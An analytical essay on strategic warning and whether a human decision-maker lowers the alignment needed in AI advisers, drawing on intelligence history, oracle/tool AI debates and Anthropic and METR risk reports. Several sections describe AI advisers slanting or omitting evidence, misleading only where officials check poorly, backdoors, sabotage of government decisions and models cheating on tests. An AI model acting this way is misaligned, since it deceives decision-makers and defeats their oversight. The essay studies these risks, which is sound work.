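# Threat assessment and strategic warning when AI only advises human decision-makers

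## What strategic warning is and where AI now advises

Strategic warning is notice that a major threat, such as an attack, is developing, given early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare. Intelligence services collect reports, images and intercepted messages, judge what they mean, and tell the presidents, ministers and commanders who decide what to do. AI systems now do part of the sifting, judging and drafting, while officials insist that people still make the decisions. An advisory AI, or adviser, is an AI system that selects, assesses or presents information for people but has no authority to act on it. Using AI this way looks safer than letting it act, since bad advice does harm only if a person relies on it. Whether it is safe enough for a state to rely on an AI that it trusts less depends on how warnings are produced and where in that process a person could notice that something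 is wrong.

Tactical warning comes minutes or hours before an attack, when aircraft are in the air or troops are leaving their start lines. A commander can use it to disperse ships or scramble fighters, but political leaders can do little with it. The American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo pointed out in *Strategic Warning* that even three hours hardly gives them time to reach a new decision and carry it out.

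Grabo argued that the evidence often gets worse as an attack draws near. Moving divisions and stockpiling supplies takes weeks or months, and an army can almost never hide it entirely. The last steps (staff conferences, handing out ammunition, the order itself) attract little notice. Japan watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for seven months in 1944 and 1945, and correctly judged that they would attack in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, and the Japanese army there had no immediate warning. Even the attacker's planned date is an unreliable guide. In a study of 162 operations that Grabo cites, about 44 per cent started later than planned and about 5 per cent earlier.

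These definitions are not settled. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found "surprisingly little consensus" among US agencies about how to define warning at all. When Grabo wrote, the US military's dictionary defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, which is nearly the opposite of what she thought it should mean. Jack Davis (2003), a CIA scholar of analytic method, distinguished tactical from strategic warning by content instead of timing. For him, tactical warning concerns a particular incident, with its place, time and method, while strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger. The two distinctions mostly coincide, because general dangers tend to become visible before particular plots do, but timing matters more for working out what a leader can still do about a threat.

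Any warning rests on a threat assessment, which is a judgement of what an adversary or hazard could do, what it is likely to do, and how sure the assessor is. Analysts call the first part capability and the second intent. Intent is harder to judge than capability because tanks can be at least roughly counted, while only a few people know what an adversary intends, and they can change their minds overnight. In October 1950, as United Nations forces drove towards the Chinese border, the US national warning committee recorded an increasing probability that Beijing had decided against open intervention in Korea. Grabo writes that UN troops met Chinese forces within the week. In September 1962, US agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis writes that they did not know how badly informed Khrushchev was about how serious American warnings were.

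### From indicator to decision

Suppose a small state learns that its larger neighbour is moving armoured units towards their common border. The neighbour says it is holding an exercise. Any warning passes through five steps.

1. Choosing what to watch. Years earlier, the small state's intelligence service drew up a list of indicators, observable signs that it expects to see if an attack is developing: tanks on rail wagons, new fuel depots, field hospitals, cancelled leave. The service points its satellites and listening posts accordingly. If field hospitals are not on the list, nobody photographs one except by luck.
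2. Selecting evidence. The satellites and intercepts yield tens of thousands of items a week. A person or a program picks out the two hundred that an analyst will read.
3. Assessing it. Two armoured divisions with fuel for ten days could reach the capital; that is capability. Whether the neighbour's president means to send them is harder. The exercise explains most of the evidence, but armies on exercise seldom need so many hospital beds.
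4. Presenting it. The assessment becomes half a page in the morning brief. "An attack is possible" and "an attack is likelier than at any time in ten years" may both be true, and they will not have the same effect on the reader.
5. The leader's decision. The prime minister can call up reserves, send an envoy, ask for more evidence or wait. A call-up empties factories, and it may frighten the neighbour into attacking.

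Real services move back and forth among these steps. The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, described analysis and decision as interactive rather than sequential, and Davis wanted policy officials to take part from the choice of topics onwards. Setting the steps out in order still helps to show what a person can check. The prime minister can question the half page, and perhaps the analyst who wrote it, but she cannot ask about a photograph that nobody took or an intercept that never reached the analyst unless another source tells her it is missing. The human check, meaning a person's chance to notice and reject bad advice before it affects a decision, may therefore be much stronger at one step than at another.

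### Misses and false alarms

A warning service can fail by giving no warning of a real threat (a miss) or by warning of a threat that does not exist (a false alarm).

| | The service warns | The service does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour is preparing to attack | Correct warning: there is time to call up reserves | Miss: the attack finds the reserves at home |
| The neighbour is only exercising | False alarm: a costly call-up, and less belief next time | Correct silence: life goes on |

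Warning on thinner evidence reduces misses but produces more false alarms. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a decision under uncertainty, in which an analyst who has seen some signals either alerts the leader now or waits to learn more, revising the probability of each scenario as evidence arrives. In the simplest version, let M be the harm from a miss, F the harm from a false alarm, and p the probability of attack. Warning is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is above F / (F + M). If a miss is fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, the service should warn at a probability of about 2 per cent and expect nearly all warnings given at that threshold to be false.

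That arithmetic leaves out how false alarms affect the people who hear them. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch about nearly every date, and he gave them a week's notice of the final one, 10 May 1940. By then the Dutch had heard too many such warnings, and Grabo records that they did not even alert their forces. Similarly, in the year before June 1950, South Korea and the United States received about one report a month that the North would attack on a specific date.

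Oster's case also shows how badly the four cells can fit real events. He had reported genuine plans, which Hitler then postponed, so his earlier warnings were wrong only about the date. A warning can also make itself false, a paradox Betts cites in his notes. If the small state calls up its reserves and the neighbour withdraws its tanks because it has lost surprise, the prime minister's critics will say there was never any danger.

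### Why warnings fail

Most thinking about strategic warning starts from Pearl Harbor. Before the Japanese attack of December 1941, American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages, and Washington could predict many of Tokyo's diplomatic moves. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She distinguished signals, the pieces of evidence that pointed to the actual attack, from noise, the mass of material that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals were scattered across several agencies and buried in noise. Much of the noise was sensible. The Philippines looked like the logical target, and earlier alerts had come to nothing and tired the forces that answered them. The signals are easy to pick out with hindsight, which an analyst in November 1941 did not have. The book's foreword adds another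 cause, a "poverty of expectations", meaning that people seldom look for what they have not imagined.

A writer in Small Wars Journal observes that, by Davis's definitions, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were tactical surprises, because Washington had long known of the broader danger. Davis came close to saying this about 2001 when he wrote that, on the public record, intelligence gave strategic warning, and officials received and believed it but did not take protective measures to match.

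This fits the harsher view Betts had put forward a quarter of a century earlier, that intelligence failures are inevitable and that the major ones stem more from leaders' psychology than from analysts overlooking data. He argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms decay. The usual remedies, such as devil's advocates or worst-case analysis, either demand time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones. His notes cite a Senate committee's finding that American decision-makers in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 had fixed on the latest raw reports and neglected refined analysis. They also describe the opposite failure in the October War of 1973, when people disregarded warning signs because finished intelligence played down the chance of war. Advice to trust the analysts would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second. Betts's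 claim that some failures will always occur does not rule out making them rarer.

How much AI can help depends on the diagnosis. If warnings fail because of noise, a machine that reads everything without tiring is close to what Wohlstetter's analysts lacked. But if the problem is mostly in the leader's mind, many failures will still happen despite better sifting, unless the adviser also changes how leaders listen.

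### Mistaken and misaligned advisers

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals want, including when they cannot check. Its principals are the people it works for, in this case the analysts, their service and ultimately the leader. Intelligence officers are familiar with the problem of alignment in people. *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name William Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so she sends someone else to find out. She then has to worry about whether the delegate is competent and whether the delegate is really doing that job.

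The small state's adviser might fail to pass on the photographs of field hospitals because its training included few pictures of military hospitals and it took the tents for a market. In that case, the adviser is mistaken. Alternatively, analysts may have given better ratings during training to reports that agreed with the prevailing view, so the system learned to produce agreement. It then recognises the tents but leaves them out because the office believes the activity is an exercise. In that case, the adviser is misaligned, because an aim other than informing the decision-maker accurately shapes its output. That aim could be hostile, but it need not be, and nobody need have intended it.

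The prime minister cannot tell from a single bad report which adviser she has, but the difference matters a good deal over time. More pictures of hospitals will probably fix the first adviser's weakness, and a test with known answers has a fair chance of exposing it. The second may pass every such test, because it agrees with its examiners, and they know the right answers. It leaves things out when the office is wrong and has no independent way of finding out. Greater ability makes the first adviser more accurate but may only make the second better at guessing what its readers want to hear.

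Enemy deception can make an AI adviser either mistaken or misaligned. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted most or all of those monthly reports before the Korean War, and an adviser that believed them would be mistaken. If an enemy tampers with the training data so that the system learns to play down movements on one stretch of border, the system is misaligned.

### What agencies use in 2026

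The CIA has been the most open about its use of AI. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports a speech on 9 April in which the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software over the coming years. They will help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and flag trends for people to review, but Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

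His director made a similar distinction in June. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that human choices will still set the direction and that "only people can decide which path to follow". He also promised to move fast, take "smart risks" and correct course.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants to use AI to sift large volumes of data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks.

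These assurances protect the fifth step, but the tools work at the second, third and fourth. A busy leader may read little beyond the key judgement, the conclusion at the top of an assessment, so a system that drafts it influences the decision even if a person approves every word.

Officials can also revise the policy that limits AI to advising, as a recent change in targeting shows, although targeting differs from strategic warning. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of War opened the way to wider use of AI in selecting targets. Under the department's revised principles, AI could initiate action while people monitor it, whereas people currently take the first step. A White House memorandum on AI for national security agencies did not directly specify how much human involvement the agencies must keep.

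The fullest public plan for AI in strategic warning is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, which Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. In April 2025, they judged that no AI system could yet forecast geopolitical flashpoints reliably, but they expected the technology to change quickly. They saw most promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and to work out what might follow immediately after a shock.

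Their plan has three phases. The first gathers and standardises data on past conflicts, including what leaders believe and how they reason, and looks for data that an adversary has hidden or poisoned. The second builds a suite of separate models from different suppliers, using data at different classification levels. Analysts compare the models' outputs with one another and with traditional intelligence, treating each output as a data point, not as finished intelligence. To check a model, agencies could give it only what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor or 11 September and see whether it predicts the attack. This phase would need an estimated 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240 million to $460 million a year, though these figures are rough. The third phase replaces the suite with a single integrated simulation, run thousands of times to show how a conflict might break out.

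Balakrishnan and colleagues believe that people will always have to validate the information and know where it came from. They also see an advantage in involving people later in the process instead of at every stage, because this frees staff for other work. They expect models to help analysts learn which indicators to prioritise, so the AI adviser would have a part in the first step as well.

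## The argument that a human decision-maker lowers the alignment needed

When officials promise that people will still make the decisions, they imply that a state can take advice from an AI that it would not trust to act. There is a good case for this, because an adviser cannot act. An AI that controls air-defence missiles can misread a radar track and shoot down an airliner in seconds, while an advisory AI that makes the same mistake produces a paragraph that has no effect until somebody believes it. People can also refuse the advice. The prime minister of the small state has an ambassador in her neighbour's capital, allies who telephone her and long experience of politicians who bluff, so she can check a claim that the border is quiet against what she already knows. Bad advice also leaves a record, since each assessment has a date and a list of sources. If one turns out wrong, an inspector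 can compare it with the raw intelligence, look for a pattern in the last hundred assessments and switch the system off.

States already treat human sources this way. They buy reports from informants who may also sell to the other side, and they read what allied services choose to share. The Dutch heard Colonel Oster's warnings without having to give him any authority. A service that turns down imperfect help and waits for a perfectly aligned adviser will keep missing whatever its tired analysts miss now.

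### Oracles, tools and scientists

AI researchers were debating this argument well before intelligence services had language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle AI" for a superintelligent system that answers questions and cannot otherwise act in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The LessWrong encyclopedia's entry *Oracle AI* lists some of the issues the paper considered, including physical confinement, which questions are safe to ask, and social engineering, in which the oracle persuades its keepers to do what it cannot. Social engineering is the main objection to the proposal, because an oracle can act through the effect its answers have on people.

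The Alignment Forum's version of the entry, also called *Oracle AI*, gives a more abstract reply. Only a few of the things a system could believe are correct, so something in it must select those, and selecting them is already pursuing a goal. By itself this should not worry a prime minister much, since true belief is about the best goal an adviser could have. It becomes a problem if training has selected answers for something else, such as approval from the people who rated them.

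Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He distinguished an agent, which carries out whatever it calculates to be best, from a tool, which displays its calculation and leaves the user to act. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows the driver a route and lets them change the criteria or ignore the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that travel time is easy to specify and a route is easy to inspect, but that for harder problems the machine would have to search through plans that no person could follow in full and work out which consequences its users would want to hear about. In the slides *AI safety*, Armstrong noted a different worry, with a question mark, that a tool might turn into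 a maximiser, a system that pushes some quantity as high as it can.

Yudkowsky's point about summaries applies to strategic warning, because a tool that only displays information still has to select what goes into the half page of the morning brief.

The most recent of these proposals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, with explicit probabilities. It would learn to explain what people say and do without learning to imitate or please them. If it worked, it would be the adviser that a warning service wants, but it would also be well aligned by any ordinary standard. The proposal therefore offers a way to achieve alignment and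 gives no reason to think that a state could manage with less of it.

The usual reply is that such systems will not stay passive. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will outperform systems that wait for questions, and that customers will pay for the better performance. A user can also ask a passive system what to do next, carry out the answer and ask again, so that the two together act as an agent. In a warning service, the pressure to give the system more autonomy would appear early, at data collection, because a system that can redirect a satellite to check a possible threat will give better warnings than one limited to last week's photographs.

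### How much a human check buys

A simple model shows how much the human decision-maker might be worth. Let p be the share of the adviser's assessments that would do harm if somebody relied on them. Let d be the catch rate, the share of that harmful advice that the human check stops. The share of all assessments that are harmful and get through is then

p × (1 − d).

If the state can tolerate a share t, then p must be no higher than t / (1 − d). A human check therefore raises the maximum tolerable p by a factor of 1 / (1 − d).

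| Catch rate d | Harmful advice that gets through | Tolerable p, compared with no check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 time |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 times |

Suppose that the small state's service issues 1,000 assessments a year and can tolerate one harmful assessment a year influencing a decision. With no check, the adviser can produce at most one harmful assessment a year. If officials catch 90 per cent of harmful assessments, it can produce ten. If they catch 20 per cent, it can produce an average of 1.25, only slightly more than with no check.

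Nearly all of the benefit comes at high catch rates, so overestimating d is dangerous. A service that believes its officials catch 90 per cent of harmful assessments will accept an adviser that produces ten a year, expecting one to get through. If the officials really catch half, five get through. Experiments on people who take advice from machines can partly answer whether officials come anywhere near 90 per cent.

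The factor also overstates the benefit of the human check, because its baseline is an unchecked AI. An AI that acts by itself may have automatic monitors, limits on what it can touch and ways to undo its actions. Suppose these safeguards stop half of its harmful actions. If an official catches 90 per cent of bad advice, the state can then tolerate five times as much bad advice as it could harmful actions by the AI acting alone, rather than ten times as much. An official who catches 20 per cent does worse than the safeguards, and if each error does equal harm, the adviser would need to be better aligned than the AI that acts by itself. An official could also catch all bad advice by rejecting everything, so d is of little use to a service unless the service also counts the good advice its officials reject.

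To catch bad advice, a decision-maker must notice it and overrule it. If the prime minister notices 60 per cent of harmful assessments but overrules only half of those, d is 0.3.

How much she notices depends partly on her own information. She can check the adviser's claims against her ambassador's cable, but not if she relies on the same adviser's summary of it. It also depends on skill, since most ministers lack an imagery analyst's ability to tell a field hospital from a market. She needs time too, and strategic warning usually leaves enough for a second opinion.

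It is harder to ensure that the decision-maker is willing to overrule the AI. If a prime minister ignores an AI adviser that has been right forty times in a row, she will have to explain why to an inquiry, whereas if she follows its advice and it is wrong, others will share the blame.

Finally, it matters whether she can reverse the decision. If she calls up reservists, she can send them home after a week if the photographs look different, so new evidence may expose the bad advice before most of the harm occurs. She cannot take back a pre-emptive strike, and although waiting feels like the most reversible choice, she cannot undo it once the attack comes. None of these factors helps her if a warning never reaches her, because she then has nothing to reject.

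### Why the average can mislead

In the model, harmful advice is spread at random among the assessments. But suppose that on 900 of the service's 1,000 assessments, officials have other sources and would catch 98 per cent of harmful advice. On the other 100, which concern the neighbour's private deliberations, they depend on the adviser and would catch 10 per cent. The average catch rate is about 89 per cent. If ten harmful assessments are spread at random, officials miss about one. If all ten are among the 100, they miss nine. An auditor who tested the officials by inserting false assessments at random would report a catch rate of about 89 per cent in both cases.

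An adviser that wanted to mislead and could tell the two kinds apart would mislead only on the 100. The same pattern can arise without any intent to mislead. An adviser that learned in training to agree with its readers makes errors where the office is already wrong and least likely to notice, so the effective catch rate for its errors could be close to zero.

A service can do better by estimating d separately for each kind of question and calculating the rate as if all the bad advice concerned the kind it checks worst. On that assumption, the tolerable p for the 100 assessments above rises by a factor of only 1.11.

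### Proofs and judgements

A person can accept some kinds of work from a maker she does not trust at all. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic, gives an example. In a project with a partner called Theorem, announced in October, Anthropic's Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The author of such a proof states the property in a formal language and sets out the steps that lead to it. A checking program then tests whether each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if one does not, regardless of whether the author was careless, brilliant or malicious.

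For false proofs, then, d is very close to 1, and a state could use an author with almost any motives. People still have to read what the theorem covers. One of these proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't cover larger inputs. Reading a theorem's statement is still far less work than writing the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

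Nothing comparable exists for the statement that the neighbour's president means to invade. Another analyst can look at the same rail wagons and hospital tents and reach a different judgement, and no rule settles which is right. Events often don't settle it either. If the adviser put the chance of attack at 30 per cent and no attack came, the estimate may have been good or bad.

Much warning work lies between these extremes. A second person can count the tanks in a sample of photographs again or retranslate an intercept. A service might therefore accept a less well aligned model for counting tanks than for judging what the tanks are for, provided that the model does not also choose the photographs. Anthropic made a similar distinction about AI used in its own research in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. It thought that its staff and automatic monitors had a moderate chance of catching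 an AI that sabotaged experiments or code. It expected monitoring to be less effective when the AI suggests hypotheses or interprets results, which are also much of an intelligence adviser's work.

### Anthropic's assessment of AI in government

In the same report, Anthropic examined eight pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The eighth is "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that influence to push government action towards its own interests or towards giving it greater powers. Anthropic believed that governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers themselves.

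For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave to succeed (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It rated the government pathway as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. To influence key decisions, the model would have to choose strategically what to show leaders and their advisers over many interactions without becoming obvious enough to raise concern. Anthropic then listed three mitigating factors.

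| Mitigating factor | Strength | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consistent propensity | Strong | Opus 4.6 appears to have no coherent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions |
| Restricted affordances | Moderate | Governments adopt new technology cautiously and would give the model a more limited role than Anthropic does |
| Monitoring | Weak | Anthropic sees little of what happens at other organisations, though their staff have a fairly good chance of noticing revealing reasoning or clumsy recommendations |

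The high frequency of assessments supports the argument that a human decision-maker lowers the alignment needed. If steering a government takes twenty misleading assessments and officials catch only 20 per cent of them, the chance that all twenty get through is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. Even a weak check is therefore likely to expose a campaign. Anthropic reasoned in this way about sabotage generally, arguing that a handful of unambiguous detected attempts could lead it to withdraw or modify the model.

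The word "unambiguous" matters, though, because an official who finds a slanted assessment will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, correct it and read the next one. The chances of catching each slanted assessment are also not independent if the slant suits what the whole office believes. And a catastrophe in strategic warning may need only one bad assessment, in the week before the attack, and the same officials would miss four out of five of those.

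The earlier *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) distinguished campaigns from single acts in its study of a weaker model, Claude Opus 4. The evidence in the full report was strongly reassuring about harm that would require the model to work reliably and evade detection for a long time, but less so about harm from one-off actions. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI thirteen years before, co-wrote the report.

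The order of the mitigating factors is less favourable to the argument. In the terms of the model, Anthropic's strong factor is a reason to think that p is low, and its weak factor is its estimate of d. Anthropic was relying mostly on alignment, meaning the AI's lack of bad motives, and hardly at all on officials catching bad advice. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but Anthropic did not claim that officials' scrutiny would be enough, even though it had good reason to reassure its government customers.

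Anthropic acknowledged that it had little evidence for the strong factor in this setting. It had run "a few very lightweight assessments" of whether the model would behave differently when managing information for a government. It also could not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an adversary plants during training and a trigger later activates, because it sees too little government use to test the model in realistic conditions. However, it thought such an attack was unlikely to succeed.

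The moderate factor may not last. Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that AI models lacked a public reputation for being highly reliable. Two months later the CIA announced its AI "coworkers". As models improve, officials will give them more to do and probably check them less.

There is some experimental evidence that models can misbehave through judgements alone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs and described cases in which the models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases show that limiting a model to sorting and labelling does not guarantee good motives. However, the scenarios were invented and the models worked as autonomous agents, so the results do not show how often a model advising a government would do the same.

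METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a separate, nearly identical version of Anthropic's sabotage assessment. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It only "mostly agree[d]" on the government pathway, and noted a significant issue with the reasoning, which relied on Anthropic's alignment tests. METR did not think those tests were sensitive enough to give strong assurance.

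METR had two main reasons. A model may recognise an artificial test and behave well because of it, and Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's tests did not catch. On one internal set of long software tasks, METR found that the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. The reviewers said their confidence rested partly on the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. Such a record is weaker evidence when the model gives advice, since a slanted assessment might not look like an incident to anyone.

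Anthropic's next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), no longer covered governments. It was published in April with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and covered six pathways, all inside the company. It left out external use because Anthropic had given the model to only a few outside customers.

The pathway reappeared in August as "undermining decisions within major governments". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so it did not come from new evidence about advice to governments.

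According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic broke each kind of risk in its August report into the probability of misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. This is p(1 − d) with a term added for the size of the harm. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

Two details in Mowshowitz's commentary bear on the claim that bad behaviour leaves a record. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models, but it excludes any step in which the model does not use a tool, such as a program or a search, on the theory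 that such a step cannot be dangerous. Mowshowitz points out that if a model used one of these steps to persuade the person reading it, the monitors would presumably not check it.

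## How the choice of indicators can produce its own alarms

A list of indicators can raise a false alarm even when every observation is true, if the analysts chose the wrong signs or added them up badly. American and British intelligence began compiling long lists of indicators in 1948. Analysts start from the preparations an attack would require, watch for the signs those preparations would leave, and add up what they find.

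### How much one sign should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the right weight for each sign. It is easiest to use with odds. A 1 per cent chance of attack, for example, is odds of 1 to 99. When a sign appears, the analyst multiplies the odds by the sign's likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the neighbour is preparing an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if the neighbour is only exercising.

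Suppose the small state's analysts start with a 1 per cent probability of attack. The neighbour then cancels its soldiers' leave. The analysts think it would do so before 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of exercises, so the ratio is 4. The odds of attack become 4 to 99, a probability of about 3.9 per cent.

Next, photographs show tanks on rail wagons and new stocks of fuel. Taken alone, each of these signs also has a ratio of 4. Multiplying all three ratios gives 64, and a 39 per cent probability of attack, but this is correct only if seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Any large exercise needs soldiers, tanks and fuel at the same time. Once the army has cancelled leave, the tanks might appear in 90 per cent of attacks and 75 per cent of exercises, a ratio of only 1.2. If the fuel also has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 5.76, and the probability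 of attack is 5.5 per cent.

| Signs seen | Points, at one per sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 1% |
| Cancelled leave | 1 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Leave, tanks and fuel, counted as separate evidence | 3 | 64 | 39% |
| Leave, tanks and fuel, allowing for the links | 3 | 5.76 | 5.5% |
| Field hospitals only | 1 | 20 | 17% |

The last row assumes that field hospitals appear before 60 per cent of attacks and in 3 per cent of exercises. Field hospitals alone are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than the other three signs together, but a service that gives each sign one point would rank field hospitals lower.

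The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If the analysts see the tanks, the fuel and the cancelled leave but look for field hospitals and find none, the 5.5 per cent should fall to about 2.3 per cent. Analysts who score only the signs that appear will miss that correction. Long lists also produce more coincidences. If a service watches 50 unrelated signs, each of which appears by chance in 5 per cent of peaceful months, it will see at least one in 92 per cent of those months.

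### Operation RYAN

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used both a computer model and a list of indicators to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. The effort was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives a detailed account based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published the review after a 12-year effort to have it declassified.

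The KGB, the Soviet security service, began using the computer model in 1979. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees supplied the data. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts considered the country safe at 60 percent and critically weak below 40 percent. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results every month.

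All this depended on the premise that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The falling score may well have been accurate, since the Soviet economy was in trouble. But it was a sign of an approaching attack only if the premise was right, and better data on Soviet labour or currency reserves could not show whether it was.

The search for indicators abroad began in earnest in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new US administration was preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence their top priority and set up a special institute to write the requirements by November. Some field officers thought the rush produced poor requirements. The Advisory Board lists some of what Moscow wanted from the United States: details of the president's airborne headquarters, the activities of the National Security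 Council, and movements of money and gold on Wall Street and of high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. Rich Americans might move their paintings if they expected a nuclear war, but they also move them for ordinary reasons such as divorce.

In February 1983, Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report on the subject every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. If officers had regularly reported that they had looked and found nothing, the estimated chance of attack should have fallen, as it did above when the field hospitals were missing. In London, however, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still sent alarming reports on Western military preparations to try to satisfy the demand for them.

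Moscow also pressed allied services to join in, and Czechoslovakia's interior minister called the work the most important strategic task his service had ever undertaken. If several stations and an allied service report worrying signs, but all are answering the same order from people who already expect a war, their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single report, even though they seem to confirm one another. Counting their reports separately is the same double counting as in the example of the tanks and the fuel, applied to officers instead of signs.

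From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it used new procedures and simulated a move through several stages of alert. Moscow told its intelligence stations to report on the alert status of American bases. Soviet forces made more than 36 intelligence flights and moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter. They also suspended other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

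How close this came to war is in dispute. In 1984, US intelligence agencies twice judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of such a danger was propaganda. The Advisory Board disagreed, concluding that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", though it found the depth of the worry hard to gauge. It acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war, and that nobody knew how much the computer model influenced the Politburo. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Pact observed the exercise calmly.

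If Miles is right, RYAN is poor evidence that a warning system can nearly start a war. It still shows that such a system can fill up with reports their writers do not believe, because that happened in London whether or not anyone in Moscow was close to acting on the reports.

Double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact services were looking for signs of a Western attack, but the Advisory Board found that nobody had linked this information to the key indicators on the US warning list. Some of the material that American agencies passed to Moscow through double agents could even have suggested preparations for a pre-emptive attack.

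### An AI adviser in the same loop

Suppose the small state lets an AI adviser propose indicators, direct the satellites and score the results. It would have good reason to, because the adviser could review every exercise the neighbour has held in thirty years, estimate how often each sign appeared, and account for the links between signs more carefully than a tired analyst with a points table.

The AI adviser chooses both the indicators and how often they are checked. Suppose a neighbouring state has ten fuel depots, and each satellite pass over a depot has a 10 per cent chance of photographing a convoy. With one pass a week over each depot, the service sees an average of one convoy a week. The adviser treats one of these as suspicious and orders daily passes over every depot. The service now sees an average of seven a week, although the neighbour has changed nothing. If the warning score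 counts convoys instead of convoys per pass, it rises, and the adviser uses the higher score to justify still more passes.

This can be a simple mistake in the scoring, or it can result from training. If analysts rated weeks higher when the adviser found something, it may have learned to propose signs that are easy to find, much as the London officers learned what Moscow wanted to read.

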